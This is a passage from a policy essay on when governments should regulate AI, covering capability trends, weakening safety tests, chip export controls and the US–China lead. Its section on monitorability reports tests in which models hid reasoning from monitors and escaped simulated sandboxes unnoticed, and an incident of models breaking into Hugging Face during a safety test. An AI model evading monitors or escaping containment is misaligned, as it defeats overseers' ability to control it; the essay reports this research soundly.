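The second theorem shows that the regulator will want to enforce the cap later, but the regulator must also still have the power to do so. If the legislature may take away that power next year, keeping the technology small this year does little to preserve the option of stopping it, because the firm will scale up as soon as the cap disappears. The government may do better to write a limit into a statute while it has the votes, even though a statute will follow new evidence less closely than a regulator would. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out foreign rivals, which one country's speed limit would not bind.

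### How far AI moves in a year

None of the three models specifies how much a regulator would learn in a given year. The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The measure, called a time horizon, is the length of the tasks that an AI model completes about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

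If the length of the tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a government that waits a year will be dealing with models that can finish tasks about ten times as long. A model that could do a day's work at the start of the year would be able to do two working weeks' worth by the end. Task length would grow by a factor of 32 over the 18-month minimum in the proposed ban on Blackwell chips, and by a factor of about 1,000 over three years of work on a bill.

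The trend may not hold. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found the same tenfold yearly growth, up from about threefold before 2024. It projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a large share of their compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). METR's November figures show no slowdown so far.

At this pace, by the time a two-year study of how a model affects office workers was published, the newest models would be able to do tasks a hundred times as long as the studied model could. Readers might still learn a lot about office workers from the study, but less about what the government should do next.

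A tenfold increase in task length doesn't mean AI is ten times as capable, let alone ten times as dangerous. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. One doubling of task length might barely change the risk, and the next might let a model do something dangerous for the first time. A government could therefore track the trend for a year and still not know how close the danger was.

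The rate of progress is better established than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace. A government that planned to act when models reached a particular horizon could be that early or late because of measurement error alone.

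For individual models the uncertainty has been much larger. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best model's horizon at the end of the year. By early March the estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the leading model when she made the forecast. But METR had few tests left that were hard enough for the new model, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to over a year of progress at the current rate.

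### Tests that wear out

METR has since added longer tasks, but these are expensive because someone has to do each task to measure how long it takes a person. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If models' horizons grow tenfold in a year, the same exercise with tasks ten times as long would take 32,000 hours. Faisal reports that METR now relies mostly on estimates of human times. Evaluators also have less time and face soaring compute costs, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

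The easiest tasks to score are also not always the most important ones. The speed of takeoff depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Research requires judgments, such as which question to study, that a computer can't check automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff scored the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the newest models were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

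AI also appears to perform less well on work inside AI companies than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's tests with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecast task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. If task lengths in real-world work were growing as fast as in METR's tests, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that they are growing more slowly, which would make the delay longer and leave more time to learn than METR's trend suggests. But these figures are averages over everyday work, and they support waiting less strongly if a few tasks that AI does unusually well matter more than the average.

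Some of the best evidence already exists, but governments and the public can't see it. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its central finding was that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, a year's wait would cover between about 16 months and three years of progress at the old pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Waiting alone won't release such evidence, but a rule requiring disclosure to the government could.

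And even METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who had seen the redacted material, remained very unsure how to interpret it.

### When models become harder to watch

Evaluators also need to know what a model will do when nobody is checking. One common method is to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts, usually with another AI system. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that this kind of oversight was likely to weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

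The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* that AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down leaves less for a monitor to read.

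In another test, AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six overall. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so monitoring still works to a degree. Because AISI told the models to try to escape, the test doesn't measure how often they would do so on their own.

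At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can give it more control over what it does write. They regard these as imperfect measures, but conclude that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

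This is a problem for all three economic models. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's, the regulator never knows less than it did before. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner grows more confident with each year that passes without visible harm, and Gans's regulator with each period of use that reveals none. But the absence of visible harm is reassuring only if a real danger would have been noticed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test would expose nine in ten dangerous models. If the model passes, the probability falls to about 4%. If the test would expose only half of them, a pass lowers the probability only to about 18%. A government that waits to understand AI better may find that its tests have become less informative in the meantime.

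Learning by doing has become riskier as well. Gans's argument concerns harms that appear when people use a product, but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, while developers are still building the systems. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. People learned from the incident, but it was a real break-in at another company, and it happened before the point at which a developer usually decides whether to release a model.

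### What to work on before the evidence arrives

A government that decides to wait still has to choose what to do in the meantime. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) considers which kinds of work against threats to humanity's survival are worth more if done early. One reason to leave work until later is nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less anyone can tell what form it will take, so detailed work on it is likely to be misdirected.

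Other considerations favour an early start. Course setting, Ord's term for changing a field's direction, is easier before people have put years into the wrong approach. People who improve their skills early can use them for longer, and a field that grows early has more people available when the danger is close. Work with more serial depth, meaning more steps that have to follow one another, also benefits from an early start because extra staff can't do much to shorten it at the last minute. Ord concluded that people should spend more of the following decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the direct work on particular risks until afterwards.

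That decade ended in 2024. By the same reasoning, direct work should now take up a larger share, because the dangers of AI are much clearer than they were in 2014. But serial depth still matters. A hundred specialists could do METR's 3,200 hours of test tasks in about a week, but adding researchers can't shorten a study that follows schoolchildren for three years. If governments will need results from slow studies, they should start those studies first and decide the details that depend on the newest models' capabilities last.

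*Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also argues for giving extra attention to dangers that might come soon. Nobody knows when they will arrive, more people will probably work on them later, and each additional person contributes less than the one before. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of arriving soon, after 100 people have worked on it, and an 80% chance of arriving late, after 1,000 have. If an extra person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people, it is worth ten times as much in the early case. The early case then accounts for more than two-thirds of the expected value of that person's work, even though it is less likely. Cotton-Barratt concluded that people might be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, because there will be no time to prepare for them later.

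The two arguments can conflict. A five-year study has a lot of serial depth, which is a reason to begin it today, but it will be useless if the danger arrives in two years. Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* recommends planning for a wide range of dates and spreading the work across them. A government could begin the five-year study and also prepare measures it could use within months, since it can't know which it will need.

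## How chip chokepoints weaken and when to use them

Advanced AI chips require several inputs that only a handful of companies supply. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the dies fast enough to keep them working. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, and one American company, Micron, supply almost all of it.

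The United States and its allies can withhold finished chips, memory or chipmaking machines from China. These controls take different lengths of time to affect Chinese AI, and Chinese companies have different ways around each, so the right time to impose each one may differ.

Analysts usually measure compute in H100s, after the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. A chip that calculates half as fast counts as half an H100. This lets analysts add up very different chips, but it ignores memory speed and software, which also matter in practice.

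### What each delay allowed

American controls on chipmaking equipment began under the first Trump administration, according to McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations analysis, *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China. No Chinese chipmaker had yet received an EUV machine, so none could stockpile them.

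The US restricted chips later, after Chinese companies had started buying them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which had been on sale for two years. The rule set limits on how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which complied because they exchanged data more slowly than the A100 and H100, though they calculated about as fast.

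Commerce took a year to restrict the A800 and H800 too, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Chinese companies gained compute equivalent to about 155,000 H100s from those chips, two and a half times what they had gained from the A100 in two years. That year accounts for a third of all the foreign compute that ChinaTalk estimates China has bought legally.

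Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated much more slowly but had fast memory that made it good at running already trained models. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before Commerce began requiring a licence for them in April 2025.

| Control | What Chinese companies had obtained before it |
|---|---|
| 2019: EUV machines | None |
| October 2022: A100 and better chips | 198,000 A100s, worth 62,000 H100s |
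| October 2023: A800 and H800 | Nearly 240,000 chips, worth 155,000 H100s |
| December 2024: high-bandwidth memory | More than 10 million stacks |
| April 2025: H20 | 1.5 million chips, worth 224,000 H100s |
| November 2026: chips rented abroad | Use of about 1 million H100s' worth |

The memory stockpile may have mattered most. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it was enough for one to two million Ascend chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Huawei also obtained nearly three million Ascend dies that TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls, according to McGuire. Analysts who took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025 found a TSMC die and Korean memory.

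Two decisions in 2025 loosened American policy. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a "diffusion rule" that would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but never fully set one out, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept renting American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

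The other decision was the approval of H200 sales in December 2025. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute that year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so those sales would also have exceeded the 2.8 million H100s' worth of compute that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use in total. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limited sales of a chip to China to half the number shipped to American customers. Nvidia had delivered no H200s to China by late February because both governments were still working out their conditions, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), so the delay preserved the control.

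On November 19, 2026 the Commerce Department restricted renting as well. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, well below the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a leading model. The rule counts linked data centres together, so companies can't avoid it by spreading the work across them. It also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where the department sees a high risk of smuggling, but exempts many American companies from this requirement.

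The department published a draft only three days before the rule took effect, which left little time to stockpile. But data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

### Smuggling and renting

Smugglers can get chips past a control even while it is in force. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute.

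Epoch's researchers combined two estimates of chip smuggling. For one, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing from legitimate supply chains, then scaled up the total, assuming that about a quarter of such cases come to light. For the other, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips a dealer typically sells. Dealers talk to reporters because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected.

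Even a small amount of smuggling matters because China makes so few advanced chips. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated how much new compute each country would get in 2026. If no American chips reached China, the United States would acquire 31 times as much as China. If smugglers took 4% of American output, the ratio would drop to about 12, because the smuggled chips would provide more compute than all of China's own factories. Better enforcement could therefore widen the gap more than a new ban.

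Chinese companies may gain more computing power by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them. ChinaTalk estimates that they could use the equivalent of about a million H100s in foreign data centres, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It doubts that they could do much large-scale training there, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia, so ChinaTalk's view seems too cautious.

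Renting is easier to reverse than smuggling, because a smuggled chip will work for years, whereas a data centre can cut off a tenant at once. A late rule on renting can therefore still undo much of the effect of the delay, although Chinese companies will keep any models they have already trained. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the Commerce Department's claims about existing rental arrangements open to legal challenge, which could delay the cutoffs.

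### Doing more with fewer chips

Better algorithms let developers achieve the same ability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for some ability, such as finding software flaws, falls by two-thirds each year. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute would then reach that ability about two years after the leader, without acquiring another chip. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival from gaining a particular ability but cannot prevent it permanently.

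But the leader can use better algorithms too, so they don't necessarily shrink its lead. Anthropic argues that they may even widen it. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take compute, so the country with more chips should find more. This effect would grow if AI systems did more of the research. However, a rival can also read published research or train its models on the outputs of better ones, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models, and that they would otherwise be further behind.

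The quality of Chinese models doesn't prove that the controls have failed, though some people take it that way. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would draw level that year, but that America would keep an advantage because it had far more chips. Training a good model takes one large run, but serving it to hundreds of millions of people, or running thousands of copies as researchers, takes many more chips. If AI's main effects come from large-scale use, two countries with equally good models could be in very different positions.

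### How far behind Huawei is

Domestic substitution is the only one of these workarounds that could end the chokepoint. Estimates of Huawei's chip output vary widely. For 2025, the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire treated 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, but Epoch now thinks Huawei made that many.

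Estimates of Huawei's share of compute differ much less:

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's chips | Huawei's compute |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | Under 3% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 4–5% of Nvidia's |
| IFP, range of analysts' forecasts | Not given | 1–2% of all American designers' |
| Epoch | 1.5 million | Under 4% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch, with only Chinese HBM | 240,000 | About 0.5% of Nvidia's |

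The counts differ partly because some analysts count dies and others count finished chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a die is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis estimated that in 2025 Huawei could get up to 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it would run out of HBM.

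Analysts also disagree about what share of Huawei's dies work. IFP cites reports that between 5% and 20% do, compared with perhaps 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Analysts also differ in how they count chips with foreign parts. Epoch's count of 1.5 million includes about 430,000 chips that use stockpiled or previously smuggled memory, and Huawei can't make more of these once that memory runs out.

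Another 750,000 of the chips in Epoch's count use slower, more common memory that Chinese companies can already make in quantity. Huawei designed these chips for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. The design is a compromise, but it shows how a company can adapt when a control blocks one part. An analyst who assumed that every Ascend needed HBM would have missed half of Huawei's 2026 output.

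Epoch does not expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia this decade. Nvidia's B300 is already almost seven times as fast as Huawei's best chip, and Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei plans to start selling its next chip, the Ascend 960, that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei can use bigger dies or connect more chips together, but Nvidia is doing the same with better dies.

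China's memory supply should improve faster. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. That forecast assumes Chinese companies will expand production very quickly. According to Downing's (2026) *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, none of them was making HBM in volume in late November 2026.

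Even on assumptions favorable to Huawei, it would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But that would still be at least half of Nvidia's output for 2026, which is about 23 million H100 equivalents. So the controls could preserve a large lead over China through 2030 and still fail to keep China below some fixed amount of compute that makes AI dangerous, if that is their aim.

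### Whether controls hasten their own end

Some of this erosion would have happened even without the controls. Researchers would still have found better algorithms, and China was already trying to build its own chip industry. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip investment fund years before the controls began.

Chip controls also weaken because people respond to them. Chinese companies had more reason to hoard memory once they expected to lose access to it. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, partly because the April 2025 restriction on the H20 gave them more customers. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips in about three months after that restriction. Restrictions also send business to Chinese chip designers such as Huawei and Cambricon. By June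 2026 the two were on course to dominate China's AI server market, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-reliance and that it is better to keep China dependent on American chips. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation has similarly argued that controls cost American firms revenue they need for research and push customers to Huawei. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips, but the mechanism is plausible. A company that can't buy Nvidia chips has to get Huawei's chips working, and in doing so finds faults that Huawei can fix.

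Epoch describes how this could improve Huawei's software, its weakest point. Huawei's engineers once tried to help the Chinese developer DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. If Chinese developers had to use Ascends for everything, they would find such problems sooner and have a strong incentive to solve them. Epoch thinks this process has only just begun, because those developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

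IFP replies that Huawei's problem is supply. It already has more customers than it can serve, so more orders would not produce more chips. It lacks memory and the machines to make better dies, and controls on equipment restrict both. IFP also expects the Chinese government to create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States does. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted the imports itself.

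China's import limits, though, weaken the arguments both for and against selling it American chips. If Beijing will buy them only until Huawei can replace them, selling more will not keep China dependent for long. But if Beijing buys few of them, selling also does less to close the gap in compute. McGuire regards the limits as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cloud executive who called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that the chips would slow China's move to self-sufficiency.

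So far the evidence favours IFP on quantity. Chinese designers have had strong demand since 2022, yet domestic HBM still supports only about a sixth of Huawei's chips. Huang's argument looks stronger over a longer period, because the revenue and practice Huawei gains now may help it in the 2030s, and nobody knows how well the equipment controls will hold until then. Nor can anyone observe how quickly China would have built its industry without US chip restrictions.

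Tightening an existing chip control should also provoke less extra substitution than imposing it did. A country's first restriction gives its rival a new reason to build factories, but China has had that reason since at least 2022, and selling it H200s now would not make it trust American suppliers again.

### How long each control takes to work

A chip ban doesn't remove chips that companies already have. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024, 14 months after the United States restricted those chips. A ban starts to affect models when developers need more compute than they already own, which usually takes a year or two. Developers outgrow their old chips sooner when the frontier moves faster. McGuire notes that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a cluster large enough to train a leading model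 today would provide less than a quarter of the compute needed to train one a year from now.

Controls on memory have little effect until companies use up their stockpiles. The United States restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, and Epoch expects the Chinese stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei's output in 2025 was therefore very weak evidence of whether the control would work. An official who judged the control by that year's figures could have dropped it just before it began to limit production.

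Equipment bans play out over the longest period. When the Dutch government blocked exports of EUV lithography machines to China in 2019, leading AI chips did not yet need them. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, used an older process that SMIC later learned to approximate, partly by printing each layer in several passes. The block became a serious handicap only when Nvidia moved to finer circuits. The handicap remains in 2026, and Epoch thinks China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If so, a substitute will have arrived at least 11 years after the block.

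These lags limit how long a government can wait to act. If it expects AI to become dangerous in three years, a chip ban that takes 18 months to affect models has to begin within the next 18 months, and an equipment ban that takes five years would come too late. If the danger is ten years away, the equipment ban has time to work.

Equipment bans also help keep a later chip ban useful, because they slow the rival's own chipmaking. Suppose a government thinks a chip ban has an 80% chance each year of remaining useful, and that stricter equipment controls would raise that to 90%. The chance that the ban would still be useful in five years rises from 33% to 59%, which is a reason to impose equipment controls before deciding on chips. IFP recommends banning sales to China of the older but still capable lithography machines that SMIC uses, and Anthropic wants to restrict their maintenance too.

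A ban on foreign machines could also create customers for Chinese machine makers. But those companies have more catching up to do than Huawei, because ASML's machines are harder to copy than Nvidia's designs.

### Which future a control suits

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* explains why people who agree about the facts can disagree about controls. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, and Tal Feldman published the essay in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or level off, whether rivals will find it easy to catch up, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The possible answers combine into eight worlds. If China is racing, chip controls fare as follows:

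| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Tighten them as far as enforcement allows | Useful for buying time, but useless if China has its own chips |
| AI levels off | Still valuable for slowing China | Little benefit, and possibly harmful |

If China isn't racing, the United States has less need to slow it down. But Sullivan and Feldman think China would start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. A chip ban imposed then would take a year or more to work, so the United States would have to act before it knew whether China would race.

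They recommend testing each policy against the world that seems most likely, then checking how much damage it would do in the others. Chip controls do fairly well because they have some value in three of the four cases in the table. They do badly where copying is easy and the main contest is to sell AI systems around the world.

The Brookings article draws on this essay to defend the H200 decision. It argues that tough controls made sense when superintelligence seemed a few years away and only American chips could produce it, because even a brief delay for China might have decided the contest. In February 2026 the article judged that AI progress had "hit a wall". If so, it argued, strict controls would achieve little while shutting American companies out of the world's largest chip market.

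Later progress contradicts the idea of a plateau. In April Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. It helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. METR's time horizons, described earlier, were still doubling every few months in November. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, but the case for a policy that depends on AI levelling off is much weaker than it was in February.

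Even if AI progress levelled off, whether to keep the controls would depend on how hard it was to catch up, as the table shows. Sullivan and Feldman would keep them if catching up remained hard. Brookings's argument requires catching up to be easy. As evidence, it mentions GLM-5, a Chinese model with good coding abilities that relies entirely on Chinese chips. GLM-5 shows that domestic chips can support a capable model, but not that China could make enough of them to train and run leading models on the scale American companies do. Brookings has a stronger argument about the cost to American suppliers, which doesn't depend on how fast AI advances.

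Anthropic takes almost the opposite view, arguing that the United States could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it acted now to stop smuggling, renting and distillation. It says 2026 may come to look like the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, because American companies have the best models, the most chips and the most money. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from the measures it recommends. Its paper describes two scenarios but doesn't calculate how many months a given policy would add to the lead.

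As a rough check, if the leader's training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year and ability depends on compute alone, a country with a fifth of the leader's compute is about 13 months behind, and one with a twelfth is about 21 months behind. For a lead of 12 to 24 months, the leader would need 4 to 18 times as much compute as the other country.

### Two policies to 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how that gap might change. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. Under a transactional policy, Washington would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington would stop smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences.

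| Policy | Gap in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

By the rough conversion above, strict enforcement would add about four months of lead in 2027. In 2030, it would add about ten months if China's chip industry grew slowly and about four if it grew quickly.

Suppose Huang's self-reliance argument is entirely right, so that in these scenarios China's output grows quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under the transactional policy. The US lead in compute would then be 5x in 2030 under either policy, but strict enforcement would have made it larger in 2027 and probably for a while afterwards. So even if Huang is right, strict enforcement would not be the worse policy up to 2030 for anyone whose main aim is a lead in compute.

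Strict enforcement of chip controls could leave China stronger after 2030. If China's chip industry had grown quickly under the controls, it would go on gaining, while a China that had relied on rented chips would have less of its own to build on. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic by then, which would partly make up for its lack of EUV machines. Strict enforcement therefore looks best if the decisive advances come before 2030. Rhodium similarly asks whether recursive self-improvement will suddenly give the frontrunner a decisive lead or take effect gradually.

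A gap in compute also differs from a lead in models. Anthropic itself estimates that American models currently lead by at least several months, whereas the conversion would turn even the smaller of Rhodium's 2027 gaps into a lead of about 16 months. Distillation may explain much of the difference, along with published research and the talent of Chinese developers. If it does, stricter chip controls alone would be unlikely to produce the lead Anthropic describes, which is presumably why Anthropic also wants to stop distillation.

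Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a compromise between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence at the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. That could combine the drawbacks of both. Beijing would keep building its own industry for fear of the next restriction, and Chinese companies would keep getting American chips through whatever gaps remained. Smuggling and unregulated renting undermine the transactional policy too, since Washington can't bargain with access that Chinese companies can get without its permission. Rhodium therefore considers closing both routes a prerequisite for either policy.

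## How a lead shrinks and when to spend it on caution

A developer that stops to test a model uses up part of its lead, and it can't regain that time unless it pulls further ahead again. Because the lead is limited, the developer has to decide when to spend it on caution.

In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could use six months of that lead to make its own AI safe. If the two countries were level, he said, the United States would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate it. He favoured export controls partly because they lengthen the lead without making American companies hurry. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an earlier essay in *Situational Awareness*, also argues that every month of lead matters for safety, because countries in a close race would drop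 their precautions for fear of losing.

### How rivals catch up

A developer's lead shrinks even if the developer never uses it for caution. Rivals make discoveries, read published research and distil better models. A developer may also publish its model's weights, which gives the model to everyone at once, including people who couldn't have built it.

Theft could be the quickest way for a lead to shrink. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the model without working out how to train it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND study as evidence that the leading companies are not on track to keep out a state's spies. Unlike time spent on other precautions, time spent on security therefore helps protect whatever lead is left.

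A leader with more compute should pull further ahead because it can do research faster. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If nothing else mattered, the American company would add nearly a month to its lead every month. That hasn't happened, probably in part because rivals copy the leader. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

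### Estimates from late 2026

The most recent estimate is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took the best open-weight model and found the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high on a general index of AI ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier.

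The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out, and it will drop when one does. Several earlier flagship models were between 71 and 175 days behind when they were released, so a government should not read much into the figure for any one day.

The gap is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months on an Epoch AI index of hacking tests, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Closed models released in March and April scored 157 and 162, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

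AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of an earlier model, GLM-5.2. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Estimate | Ability compared | Gap between open and closed models |
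|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

These comparisons give a rough estimate of the American lead over China, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. They cover only models that the public can use, and companies in either country may have better ones in private. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

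It is harder to measure how the gap is changing than how large it is now. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on a single set of tests, because each test reflects what mattered when it was designed.

### What a pause in 2023 would have been for

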